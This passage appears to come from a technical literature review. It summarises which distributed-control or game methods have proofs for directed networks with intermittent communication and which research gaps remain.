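None of these six methods comes with a proof for a directed network with intermittent communication. The theorems for growing link weights, deadlines and data-driven gains don't cover even a fixed directed network. Mudrik and colleagues name directed and time-varying networks as next steps. None of the papers in the table combines a deadline with intermittent communication, or shared limits with directed links. Qian and Ding's rule, in which players tune their own gains under jamming, does at least address intermittent communication without global constants.
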